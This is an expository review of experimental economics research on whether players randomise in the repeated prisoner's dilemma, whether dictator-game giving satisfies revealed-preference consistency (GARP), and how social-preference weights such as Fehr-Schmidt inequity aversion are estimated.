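Breitmoser (2015) proposed that most people who cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma do randomise. He estimated 90% semi-grim where Fudenberg and colleagues had estimated 55% tit-for-tat. Across four experiments, he found that players cooperated on average roughly 90% of the time after both had cooperated, 30% after only one had, whichever player it was, and 10% after neither had. His explanation was that players expect cooperation after mutual cooperation and defection after mutual defection, but are unsure what to expect when only one of them has cooperated.

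Backhaus and Breitmoser extended the analysis to 12 experiments with 32 treatments, more than 1,900 subjects and almost 145,000 decisions. In the second halves of sessions, subjects cooperated after 97% of cc rounds, 33% of cd rounds, 38% of dc rounds and 4% of dd rounds.

These averages do not establish that anyone randomises. A rate of 33% after cd could mean that everyone cooperates a third of the time or that a third of subjects always cooperate. Backhaus and Breitmoser therefore tested whether each individual's choices differed from a fair coin, using subjects who had moved at least five times after the same kind of round. Five identical moves were enough for a significant difference. In the second halves of sessions, 92% of subjects differed significantly after cc and 90% after dd, but only 31% did after cd, where every common pure strategy except always cooperate prescribes defection.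 The test misses some pure players, because someone who intends to defect five times but trembles 10% of the time will defect all five times with a probability of only 59%. But in a population of such players, well over 31% would still differ significantly.

Backhaus and Breitmoser designed their main comparison to favour pure strategies as much as possible. In each treatment they fitted nine mixtures built around always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, some with an adjustable cooperation rate in the first round. They fitted each mixture under three assumptions: between supergames, players keep their strategy, draw a new one at random, or switch as in a hidden Markov model. They then used the best of these 27 models in each treatment, with no penalty for choosing among them. Across the 32 treatments, this allows 27³², or about 10⁴⁶, combinations of models.

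The table compares the best of these combinations with models that allow randomisation. Lower scores are better. The scores resemble the Bayesian information criterion but also penalise types that are hard to tell apart.

| Model | First halves of sessions | Second halves of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Best pure-strategy model in each treatment | 24,919 | 22,070 |
| Always defect and two unrestricted memory-one strategies | 24,202 | 20,410 |
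| Always defect and two semi-grim types, with probabilities fixed at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 | 24,205 | 21,739 |
| The same three types, with probabilities estimated for each treatment | 24,201 | 20,545 |

Even the model with fixed probabilities scores better than the best pure-strategy combination, although its advantage in the second halves of sessions is not statistically significant. The models with estimated probabilities are clearly better in both halves.

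Backhaus and Breitmoser settled on three types of player: defectors, strong cooperators and cautious cooperators. Defectors almost always defect. In the first round, strong cooperators cooperate more than 90% of the time in most treatments, while cautious cooperators cooperate on average between 20% and 50% of the time. After that, both types of cooperator follow the same semi-grim strategy.

The shares of the three types vary with the incentives. To compare games with different payoffs, the researchers rescale them so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A player then gains g by defecting on a cooperator and loses ℓ by cooperating with a defector. The important threshold is

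δ* = (g + ℓ) / (1 + g + ℓ)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5, so the threshold δ* is 0.6. As the continuation probability approaches this threshold, cooperators replace defectors, and above it strong cooperators start to outnumber cautious ones. The semi-grim strategy changes little with the payoffs, and Backhaus and Breitmoser could not explain it as a response to expected earnings.

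Heller and Tubul (2023) reached a similar result without choosing candidate strategies in advance. They estimated each subject's cooperation rate in every situation and grouped subjects with similar rates, which produced five clusters. Backhaus and Breitmoser write that each cluster either always defects or is closer to semi-grim than to any pure strategy. They suspect that five is too many, because this kind of clustering produced spurious types in their coin-tossing simulation.

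The evidence against pure strategies depends on modelling them with the same tremble rate after every history. Semi-grim, a randomising strategy, lets behaviour be almost fixed after cc and dd and highly variable after cd and dc. A player who intends to play tit-for-tat but makes most of her mistakes after cd and dc would produce the same pattern without meaning to randomise.

### Asking players to write their strategies down

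Romero and Rosokha asked subjects for their strategies instead of inferring them. In their main treatment, 124 subjects wrote if–then rules that could depend on the last round and set the probability of cooperation with a slider from 0 to 100. This allowed 101⁵, or about 10 billion, strategies. Subjects played ten supergames in the ordinary way and practised with their rules for another ten. The rules then played 40 supergames automatically, and subjects could revise them once, halfway through.

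In their final strategies, 83 of the 124 subjects (67%) randomised, and 37 (30%) wrote exactly tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect. Nobody wrote semi-grim, and even when Romero and Rosokha allowed deviations of up to 25 percentage points, only ten subjects' strategies matched it. More often, subjects who randomised wrote an approximate form of tit-for-tat, which the researchers call mixed tit-for-tat. A representative example is (1, 0.95, 0.25, 0.60, 0.10), which cooperates much more often after dc than after cd.

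Romero and Rosokha then estimated the strategies from the moves alone, without using the rules players had written. They used the six flexible types from Breitmoser's study as candidates, and semi-grim was the most common, with an estimated share of 35%. About half of all moves followed dd and another 30% followed cc, where semi-grim makes much the same predictions as grim trigger or tit-for-tat. After the rarer cd and dc rounds, its adjustable probability can be fitted to whatever players did. The candidates also did not account for the first round, so players could be classified as semi-grim whether they opened with cooperation or defection. Of the players classified as semi-grim, the largest group had written strategies close to grim trigger.

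Using a list of 20 pure strategies led to the opposite mistake of classifying many mixed tit-for-tat players as pure tit-for-tat players. This list did recover the prevalence of tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect, together with strategies close to them. But neither list could have established whether people randomise.

The slider may have encouraged randomisation, because 99 of its 101 positions produced a random rule. Romero and Rosokha therefore ran further treatments in which subjects first chose between a fixed and a random rule and could make the rule depend on up to eight earlier rounds. About 53% still randomised with a continuation probability of 0.95, and 55% with 0.75. However, their moves scored about 10 for randomness, compared with 21 in the main treatment, on a scale from 0 (a fixed move) to 100 (a fair coin). Some subjects in the main treatment had probably used randomness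 as a substitute for a longer memory.

Randomisation also declined with experience. When subjects in the main treatment could revise their rules, 67 of the 84 with random strategies changed them, compared with 8 of the 38 with pure ones. Of the subjects who made changes, 48 made their strategy less random and 24 made it more random.

### Does writing a strategy down change it?

Backhaus and Breitmoser argue that the 35% estimate is weak evidence about their own method, because Romero and Rosokha's subjects had written strategies that were not among the candidates, so the estimation had to assign them to other strategies. To check whether pure players could be mistaken for semi-grim ones, Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated groups of 50 players who used pure strategies in the proportions that earlier studies had estimated. Their procedure recognised the strategies as pure in 93% of simulations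 and mistook them for semi-grim in fewer than 2%. These simulations covered only players who use the listed pure strategies, so they do not rule out confusion between semi-grim and mixed tit-for-tat.

They also object that writing a strategy down changes the incentives. A player who commits to one strategy for 20 supergames spreads her risk over hundreds of moves. Backhaus and Breitmoser compare this to buying lottery tickets that each pay $10 or nothing with equal probability. A slightly risk-averse person might refuse to pay $4 for one ticket but pay $99.35 for 20, or nearly $5 each. A player may likewise write down a riskier strategy than she would follow if she chose move by move.

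In Romero and Rosokha's experiment, cooperation after cd fell from 35% in ordinary play to 27% while subjects practised with their rules, and then to 17% and 12% in the two automatic stages. Subjects could override their rules in any round during practice, so part of the fall came before anyone was committed, and commitment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Romero and Rosokha suggest that subjects also thought harder about their choices and learned from experience.

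Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared play with and without asking subjects for their strategies. After a period of ordinary play, 246 subjects answered five questions: what to do in the first round, and what to do after each possible outcome of the previous round (cc, cd, dc and dd). They could not specify probabilities. For the next 20 minutes they still made their own moves and could revise their answers between supergames. After that, their answers determined their moves.

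Asking for strategies changed overall cooperation by between −4 and +4 percentage points in the four treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette could compare with their 2011 experiment, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The estimates for cooperation after cd are less precise. They rule out a fall as large as the one from 35% to 17% in the two treatments that paid 48 points for mutual cooperation, but not in the two that paid 32 points, as Romero and Rosokha's experiment did. Subjects stopped choosing moves once their answers became binding, so the comparison can show whether drawing up a plan changes behaviour, but not whether being committed to it does.

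The written answers can also be used to test strategy frequency estimation on real people. In a restricted sample, the estimated share of always defect was within 11 percentage points of the written share in all five treatments. Tit-for-tat was harder to estimate. Its written and estimated shares were both 50% with δ = 0.9, but with δ = 0.75 and 48 points for mutual cooperation, the written share was 36% and the estimated share was 13%. In that treatment, the estimate for grim trigger was too high.

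Backhaus and Breitmoser have good evidence that pure strategies with uniform trembles describe ordinary play poorly. Romero and Rosokha have shown that many people choose to randomise when they have the means, and that the estimated share of semi-grim can be large even when nobody uses it. They now disagree mostly about behaviour after cd and dc rounds. In Romero and Rosokha's experiment, cooperation rates after these rounds were 35% and 45% in ordinary play, which is fairly close to semi-grim, but 17% and 46% under the written rules, which is closer to tit-for-tat. Researchers could test whether commitment causes this difference by letting subjects write rules that randomise and bind for only one supergame.

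## Do giving choices fit any consistent preference?

The recipient in a dictator game has no move, so researchers can study the giver's preferences without knowing her beliefs. Before they estimate how much weight she puts on the other person's payoff, they can test whether her choices fit any stable preference. If no utility function fits, an estimated weight does not describe anything she was maximising.

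### Prices and contradictions

Any single division of $10 fits some preference, so to find contradictions, researchers have to vary how much the giver gives up for each dollar the other person receives. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked subjects to divide tokens that could be worth more to one person than to the other. In one task, each of 60 tokens was worth one point if the subject kept it and two points if she passed it on, so she gave up half a point for each point the other person received. In another task, she gave up three points for each one. Each choice reveals that she likes the chosen split at least as much as every other split available to her.

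Suppose a subject has 12 to spend. At first a unit for herself costs 1 and a unit for the other person costs 2, and then the prices swap. The table shows what four subjects buy, with their own units listed first.

| Subject | Own unit costs 1, other's costs 2 | Own unit costs 2, other's costs 1 | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 12, 0 | 6, 0 | Yes |
| Equalises payoffs | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | Yes |
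| Maximises the total | 12, 0 | 0, 12 | Yes |
| Gives more when giving is dearer | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | No |

No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce both of the last subject's choices. At the second prices, she chose 5 and 2, although 2 and 5 would have cost only 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 9 and left her with 3 to spend. At the first prices, she chose 2 and 5, although 5 and 2 would also have cost 9.

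The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that involve a chain of several choices. If a subject picks split A when she could afford split B, her choice directly reveals a preference for A over B. If she also picks B when she could afford split C, her choices indirectly reveal a preference for A over C. GARP requires that if her choices reveal a preference for one split over another, directly or indirectly, she never picks the second when the first costs strictly less than her budget.

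The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is all that utility maximisation requires. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) uses a version of his theorem in which a finite set of choices from such budgets satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. The researcher doesn't need to guess the function's form, even to make predictions. For example, a subject who picks 2 and 5 at the first prices will violate GARP unless she gives the other person more than 4 units at the second prices.

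People who make many choices usually violate GARP at least once, so researchers also measure how severe the violations are. Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, relaxes the test by counting a choice as preferred only to splits that cost at most a fraction e of the budget. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example, each rejected split cost 9 out of a budget of 12, so the index is 0.75. An index of 1 means that the choices either satisfy GARP or would satisfy it after an arbitrarily small change.

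### Two experiments

Andreoni and Miller recruited 176 students from economics courses. Most faced eight budgets, and the 34 in the last session faced eleven. Across these budgets, the price of giving a point ranged from a quarter of a point to four points. The researchers then picked one of each subject's decisions at random and carried it out, with another participant as the recipient.

Fisman and colleagues wanted enough choices to study each person separately. The 76 Berkeley undergraduates in their study each saw 50 randomly drawn budgets as graphs on a screen and clicked on the split they wanted.

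| | Andreoni and Miller | Fisman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets per subject | 8 or 11 | 50 |
| Subjects with no violation of GARP | 90% | 11% |
| Subjects with an index above 0.95 | 98% | 54% |
| Always kept everything | 23% | 26% |
| Equalised payoffs, exactly or nearly | 14% | 3% |
| Gave to whoever gained more per token | 6% | 3% |

In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 18 subjects violated GARP, but for 14 of them a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation. Only three had an index below 0.95. In the later experiment, only eight subjects had no violations, and all eight kept everything every time. Another 13 subjects had an index between 0.90 and 0.95.

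Both experiments found large differences between people. Andreoni and Miller sorted their subjects into three simple types, assigning those who fitted none exactly to the nearest one. Overall, 47% were classed as selfish, 30% as equalising payoffs and 22% as maximising the total. Fisman and colleagues found that among people who gave, more leaned towards raising the total than towards reducing differences in payoffs, but they had to assume a particular form of utility function to show this.

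Ordinary budgets cannot reveal a wish to make the other person poorer, because a subject who gives less always keeps more. Andreoni and Miller therefore gave the students in their last session five further decisions, in which the division of tokens was fixed and the subject chose how many cents each token was worth, from 0 to 10. A subject who held 10 tokens when the other person held 130 could reduce the gap only by making both of them poorer. Eight of the 34 subjects chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when they were behind. For four of the eight, no convex preference (one that favours mixtures over extremes) could explain all their choices, even if it included a dislike of the other person's gains.

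The published version of the Berkeley study, by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), added two experiments. One used budgets for three people to separate the trade-off between oneself and others from the trade-off between two other people. The other used step-shaped sets of options to identify behaviour that no well-behaved preference could produce.

### How often would random choices pass?

A high pass rate means little if almost any choices would pass. Budget lines that never cross cannot produce a contradiction, and even lines that do cross may rarely produce one. The two lines in the worked example cross where both people receive 4. A subject contradicts herself only if she chooses a point on the first line where her own payoff is below 4 and a point on the second line where the other person's payoff is below 4. Each of these ranges covers a third of its line. If subjects picked points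 at random, with every point on a line equally likely, 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, would contradict themselves and about 89% would pass.

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed using such random choosers as the benchmark. The power of the test is the share of random choosers who violate GARP. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 random choosers and found violations in 78% with eight budgets and 95% with eleven. Fisman and colleagues simulated 25,000 with 50 budgets, and all of them violated GARP.

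Random choosers pass more often under the more lenient standard, an index of 0.95. In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) repeated the simulation for the original altruism experiment, and about 41% of random choosers met this standard. In the experiment itself, 173 of 176 subjects met it, far more than random choice could plausibly produce, so most subjects were clearly not choosing at random. But passing is weaker evidence about any one subject, because the observed pass rate is only about 2.4 times the rate for random choosers.

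The same index can therefore be strong evidence of consistency in one experiment and weak evidence in another. Fisman and colleagues found that random choosers had an average index of 0.91 with eight budgets and 0.60 with 50. With 50 budgets, only 12 of 25,000 random choosers exceeded 0.90, compared with 54 of the 76 real subjects. This is stronger evidence of consistent preferences than the 98% pass rate in the shorter experiment, even though a smaller share of subjects passed. Five subjects scored below the random average, so their choices were no more consistent than random ones.

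The test's power also depends on which splits people actually choose. If the budget lines cross only at splits that nobody wants, real subjects will pass even though subjects choosing at random would fail. To check for this, Andreoni and Miller built artificial subjects by drawing each choice at random from those that real subjects had made on that budget. Of these artificial subjects, 76% violated GARP with eight budgets and 86% with eleven. Real subjects therefore passed because each person's choices were consistent with one another. But Andreoni and colleagues warn that this procedure can exaggerate the test's power when a population contains distinct types, because it combines one person's selfish choice with another's equal split. They propose drawing mostly from the choices of people who behaved similarly on the other budgets.

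### Disputes about the index

*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) reports that Varian, who popularised the threshold of 0.95, suggested it for "sentimental reasons". It also criticises most empirical papers for interpreting an index of 0.8 as meaning that a person wastes 20% of her income. Waste implies that she could have reached the same level of well-being for less, but it is unclear what that level would be, because no utility function fits her choices exactly.

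Waste could instead mean the amount she would have saved by buying each split at the other split's prices. In the worked example, that would have cost 9 + 9 = 18 instead of 24, a saving of 25%, which matches the index of 0.75. If her second choice had been 5.5 and 1 instead of 5 and 2, it would have cost 7.5 at the first prices, and the saving would have risen to 31%. The index would still be 0.75, because relaxing the test just enough to remove one of the two conflicting comparisons ends the contradiction. The money pump index, which Echenique developed with two colleagues, measures the saving.

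Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, defend a narrower interpretation based on cost inefficiency, in which a person spends more than she needs to reach her utility targets. An index of 0.75 then means that some utility function ranks each of her choices at least as high as anything costing less than 75% of her budget. Echenique recommends this wording but doubts that the index ranks people correctly. He imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, with the same pair of conflicting preferences. Alice follows one of them in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice is plainly more consistent, yet both have an index of 0.8.

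Another measure, the Houtman–Maks index, is the largest share of a person's choices that is free of contradictions. It would be 90% for Alice and 50% for Bob. Fisman and colleagues point out that it can discard a choice over even a trivial violation.

The choice of index may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, 2025) calculated four indices for 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, using a risk task and the customers' food purchases. Within each setting, the indices ranked people similarly, with an average correlation of 0.81. But indices can agree and still all be poor measures of how stable someone's preferences are.

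Chen and colleagues also avoided a fixed threshold. In a separate experiment, 302 customers divided money with another person under 22 sets of prices. The researchers repeatedly shuffled each customer's spending shares among her budgets and recalculated the index. They classed 79% of the customers as approximate utility maximisers, meaning that fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than the customer's real choices.

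### Preferences, rules and norms

Afriat's theorem shows that a utility function could have produced the choices, but not that the subject cared about the payoffs in that function. Someone who passes on a fifth of her tokens every time, without looking at the prices, satisfies GARP because her choices exactly match those of a person who maximises a certain weighted product of the two payoffs.

Fisman and colleagues identified five Berkeley subjects whose division of spending hardly changed with the price of giving, and the estimates imply that all five spent about half of each budget on each person. These subjects may have had a precise preference about payoffs, or they may have followed a rule of clicking near the middle of every line.

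Chen and colleagues found more direct signs of such habits. When the two prices were similar, about a quarter of their subjects consistently chose options near the middle. Of those who did so in a task about risky investments, 45% also did so in the giving task, compared with 20% of everyone else. The researchers think this overlap is more likely to reflect a common way of dealing with similar screens than a link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to other people. Subjects' efficiency indices in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.41. In the larger sample, however, consistency in the risk task was unrelated to consistency in buying meat and vegetables over two years. A high index in a giving experiment is therefore weak evidence that someone makes consistent decisions elsewhere.

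Norms and self-image raise a similar problem. One subject may equalise payoffs because she enjoys seeing the other person do as well as she does, another because she thinks people ought to split equally, and a third because she would feel greedy otherwise. All three choose 4 and 4 in the worked example and have an index of 1.

People's choices may differ when the situation changes, but a budget experiment changes only the tokens and prices. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, a 2022 review of experiments, describes games in which people's choices fit no preference about outcomes alone, and others in which the words used for the actions seem to matter. In a budget experiment, a subject who responds to the word "pass" sees it in every decision, so her choices can still be consistent. Andreoni and Miller allowed for this by treating preferences as dependent on the rules, the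 degree of anonymity and how the experimenter frames the decision. They tested whether preferences are consistent within one such setting, and left open how preferences change between settings.

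## How much weight do players put on others' payoffs?

A giver whose choices are perfectly consistent may care a great deal about the other person or not at all. To measure how much she cares, researchers assume a particular utility function and estimate its parameters. The two most common functions let the weight on the other person's payoff depend on whose payoff is higher.

### Two utility functions

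According to Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, the most cited model of social preferences is one that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If x is the player's own payoff and y the co-player's, her utility is

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

α is the utility a player loses for each point by which she is behind her co-player, and β is the utility she loses for each point by which she is ahead. If α = 0.75 and β = 0.4, her utility is −3.75 when she gets 0 and the co-player gets 5, and 3 when the payoffs are reversed. With more than one co-player, the model averages these losses across them.

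Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also assumed that β lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a β above 1 would throw away her own money just to reduce her lead. Economists often call α envy and β guilt. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) objects to the term "guilt" because it normally describes a reaction to something one has done, while β concerns only who has more.

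Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a more flexible function in 2002. In the notation of *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021), it is

U = (1 − ρr − σs)x + (ρr + σs)y

where r is 1 if the player is ahead and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if she is behind and 0 otherwise. The parameter ρ is therefore the weight she puts on the co-player's payoff when she is ahead, and σ is the weight when she is behind. The rest of the weight, up to a total of 1, goes to her own payoff. Their full model also lowers the weight on a co-player who has behaved badly.

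For two players and without that extra term, the two functions are the same, with ρ = β and σ = −α. But Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out a positive σ, which would mean that a player wants to help someone who already has more. Charness and Rabin did not restrict either weight.

| Preference | Weight when behind (σ) | Weight when ahead (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Inequity averse | negative | positive |
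| Altruistic | positive | positive |
| Spiteful | negative | negative |
| Maximises the total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A player with a positive weight w will sacrifice up to w/(1 − w) points to give the co-player one point. With a weight of 0.25, for example, she will sacrifice up to a third of a point.

### What a single choice reveals

Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game receives an offer of a share s of the money, where s is less than half. If she accepts, she gets s and the proposer gets 1 − s, so her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she rejects, her utility is 0. She is indifferent when

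α = s / (1 − 2s)

A responder who accepts any share of at least 0.3 and rejects anything lower has an α of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If her threshold is 0.2, α is 0.33, and if it is 0.4, α is 2. She moves last, so the observer can infer α without knowing what she expects.

One decision does not reveal a responder's threshold. If she accepts an offer of 30%, her α is at most 0.75, but it could be zero. If she also rejects 20%, her α is more than 0.33. Only further offers between 20% and 30% can narrow the range.

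The prisoner's dilemma gives a bound on β. If a player is sure that her co-player will cooperate, cooperating earns them 3 points each, so her utility is 3. Defecting earns her 5 points and the co-player none, so her utility is 5 − 5β. She cooperates only if β is at least 0.4. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − S), where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

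If she is less sure that the co-player will cooperate, the threshold rises and also depends on α, because she may end up with less than the co-player. When she thinks the co-player will cooperate with probability p, she needs a β of at least 0.4 + (1 − p)(1 + 5α)/(5p).

| Belief that the co-player cooperates | Lowest β if α = 0 | Lowest β if α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
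| 50% | 0.60 | 1.35 |

In the last case she never cooperates, because β cannot exceed 1. So the bound that an observer infers from seeing her cooperate depends on what he assumes about her beliefs and her α.

In an ordinary dictator game, each dollar the giver hands over costs her a dollar and reduces her lead by two. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she keeps everything if β is below 0.5 and splits equally if it is above 0.5. The model cannot explain why someone would hand over $2 out of $10, unless the choice is an error or she is indifferent.

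### The dispute over the first calibration

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β to match behaviour in earlier ultimatum experiments. The table adds the acceptance threshold that each α implies.

| α | Lowest share accepted | Assumed proportion of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 44% | 10% |

They assumed that β was 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. They then used these numbers to explain behaviour in other games.

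Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, argued for stricter standards in the field, using Fehr and Schmidt's work on inequity aversion as a case study. They held that the data did not support the claims made for inequity aversion. Among other charges, they said that Fehr and Schmidt had not really calibrated the model on ultimatum data, and that the calibration did not explain behaviour in four other games. Fehr and Schmidt rejected this and replied that their critics had already withdrawn two other charges. They attributed one of those to an error in Shaked's analysis, perhaps caused by a misprint of "<" for "≤" in a proposition. Binmore and Shaked answered that nobody had challenged any of the facts in their case study. Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended the model by citing other experiments that support inequity aversion.

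That defence concerns whether people dislike inequality, which can be true even if the calibration is poor. Ultimatum data place each person's α within a range, so someone whose threshold lies between 25% and 33% could have any α between 0.5 and 1. The data are even less informative about β. A proposer with a β of 0 and one with a β of 0.25 both want to make the lowest offer they are sure the responder will accept. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how likely each proposer thought rejection was.

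### From many choices to an estimate

A researcher can narrow the bounds by observing more choices in which the player would have to give up different amounts, but real choices often contradict each other. Suppose a player who is well ahead faces four tasks, in which she can give up 10, 20, 40 or 80 points to give the co-player 100. She gives up 10 and 40 but refuses to give up 20 or 80. Giving up 40 requires a weight of at least 0.29, and refusing to give up 20 requires a weight of at most 0.17, so no single weight fits all four choices.

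The logit choice rule allows for such mistakes. Giving at cost c changes her utility by 100ρ − c(1 − ρ). The table shows the likelihood of her four choices for a precision λ of 0.05 per point.

| Weight when ahead (ρ) | Likelihood of the four choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 | 0.093 |
| 0.26 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 |

The best estimate is about 0.26, but weights of 0.2 and 0.3 fit the choices nearly as well. Four choices are too few to estimate the weight precisely, especially since a researcher usually has to estimate λ as well.

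Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, collected 117 choices from each subject and repeated them all three months later. Each choice was between two ways to divide points between the subject and another person, with 100 points worth one Swiss franc. In 39 dictator games, they varied the cost to the subject of raising or lowering the other person's payoff. The subject got fewer points than the other person under both options in 13 of these games, more under both in another 13, and fewer under one but more under the other in the remaining 13. They chose many of these costs to distinguish people who care slightly about others from people who don't care at all.

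The remaining 78 choices were the same dictator games with an earlier move by the other person. For example, the other person could impose a division of 550 for the subject and 530 for himself, or let her choose between 1,050 for herself and 270 for him, or 690 for herself and 390 for him. Letting her choose was kind, because both of her options were better for her and worse for him than the division he gave up. In other games it was unkind, because he gave up a division that was better for her than either of her options, in the hope of getting more himself. Subjects said which option they would pick if the other person let them choose.

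Comparing these choices with the plain dictator games shows how much the earlier move mattered. The model adds one amount to the weight on the other person's payoff after a kind act and another after an unkind act.

The researchers recruited 200 students in Zurich, and 174 returned for the second session. They excluded 14 who switched back and forth too often for their weights to be estimated.

### Three types and no selfish one

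Bruhin and colleagues first estimated one set of weights for all 160 subjects. In the first session, the average player put a weight of 0.26 on the other person's payoff when ahead and 0.08 when behind. This player would pay about 33 cents to give someone with less money a dollar. But at some prices, up to 20% of subjects paid to make the other person poorer, which a player with positive weights would do only by mistake.

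The researchers therefore estimated a finite mixture model, in which each type has its own weights and its own precision. Unlike the candidates in strategy frequency estimation, the types were not fixed in advance. Only their number was, and the researchers compared models with two, three and four types using the normalised entropy criterion:

NEC = −Σ_i Σ_k θ_ik ln θ_ik / (ln L_K − ln L_1)

Here θ_ik is the probability that subject i belongs to type k, and L_K is the likelihood with K types. A subject classified with certainty adds nothing to the numerator, while one who is equally likely to belong to any of three types adds ln 3, or about 1.1. The denominator is the improvement in fit over a single type, so a lower value means less ambiguous classification relative to the gain in fit. Three types gave the lowest value in both sessions.

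| | Strongly altruistic | Moderately altruistic | Behindness averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of subjects, first session | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| Share of subjects, second session | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| Weight when behind (σ), first session | 0.159 | 0.065 | −0.437 |
| Weight when behind (σ), second session | 0.193 | 0.061 | −0.328 |
| Weight when ahead (ρ), first session | 0.463 | 0.130 | −0.147* |
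| Weight when ahead (ρ), second session | 0.494 | 0.095 | −0.048* |
| Change after a kind act, first session | 0.151 | −0.001* | 0.170* |
| Change after an unkind act, first session | −0.053 | −0.027 | −0.077* |

(An asterisk marks estimates that do not differ significantly from zero.)

On the first session's estimates, strong altruists would pay 86 cents to give a dollar to someone with less, and 19 cents to give one to someone with more. Moderate altruists would pay 15 and 7 cents. A behindness-averse subject would pay about 30 cents to take a dollar from someone who is ahead of her. (Bruhin and colleagues report 78 cents, but that figure divides 0.437 by 1 − 0.437, whereas their utility function requires dividing by 1 + 0.437.)

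In the example above, a strong altruist has to give up 360 points for the other person to gain 120. Under the logit rule, she has an 8% chance of doing so in the plain dictator game and a 24% chance after the kind move. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, only the strong altruists have a weight above 0.4, so only they would cooperate if they were sure the other player would.

No type is purely selfish, although Bruhin and colleagues' method did find a selfish type in simulations where one existed. Earlier studies had included a selfish type from the start and assigned between 44% and 54% of subjects to it. Those subjects are probably much the same people as the moderate altruists. Moderate altruists behave selfishly when helping costs more than 15 cents per dollar, and the earlier experiments could not distinguish them from selfish people because their tasks did not focus on cheaper ways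 of helping. Some subjects may well have been selfish, since the finding concerns the average weights of a group and individual estimates varied widely around them.

After three months, 76% of subjects fell into the same type as before, including 84% of moderate altruists and 74% of strong altruists, but only nine of the 19 behindness-averse subjects. The models with two and four types changed much more between sessions. The effect of kindness was the least stable part of the model, falling from 0.072 to 0.029 for the average player.

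### Predicting behaviour in new games

In the second session, the same subjects also played ten trust games. If the other person trusted her, the subject could keep 1,200 points and leave him with none, or pay a cost to give him 900. The cost ranged from 0 to 900 points across the games. The second session's weights imply that a strong altruist will repay trust at any cost up to about 880 points and a moderate altruist at any cost up to about 90, while a behindness-averse subject will never repay it, apart from errors.

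Strong altruists were by far the most trustworthy. The table shows how much of the variation in behaviour the researchers could explain with different information about each subject. In the reward and punishment games, subjects saw how the other person had treated them and could then pay to raise or lower his payoff by ten times what they spent.

| Information used | Trust games | Reward and punishment games |
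|---|---|---|
| Personality, cognitive ability and demographics | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| The same, plus her type's weights | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| The same, plus her own weights instead | 34.3% | 25.1% |
| The same, plus both sets of weights | 37.4% | 30.2% |

The model with three types has 12 preference parameters, while estimating separate weights for every subject takes 640. The extra 628 add almost nothing, probably because each person's estimates partly fit noise.

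Some of the model's other failures don't show up in averages. Behindness-averse subjects repaid trust about as often as moderate altruists did, although the model predicts from their weights that they never would. Both kinds of altruist punished people who had chosen a selfish division, although the estimated effect of unkindness was far too small to outweigh their altruism. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in these games than in the ones they used to estimate the model.

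### Where are the inequity-averse players?

None of the three types fits Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that players put a negative weight on another player's payoff when behind and a positive weight on it when ahead. One possible reason is that no dictator game in the experiment offered an equal split. Bruhin and colleagues cite an ultimatum experiment in which 71% of proposers chose an equal split of 10 each over keeping 17 and offering 3. When the equal split was replaced with 9 for the proposer and 11 for the responder, only 33% chose the 9 and 11 split.

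Rudolf Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test offers an equal split and does not assume a particular utility function. The subject repeatedly chooses between an equal division, say 10 each, and an unequal one. The other person's unequal payoff is always 13 in one list and always 7 in another, while the subject's own payoff rises from 8 to 12 in both. If she accepts 9 for herself and 13 for the other person, she gives up a point to help someone who will be ahead of her. If she turns down 11 and 13, she gives up a point to avoid being behind. If she turns down 11 and 7, she gives up a point to avoid leaving the other person behind. Someone who turns down both 11 and 13 and 11 and 7 is averse to inequality in both directions, and where she switches in each list shows how strongly.

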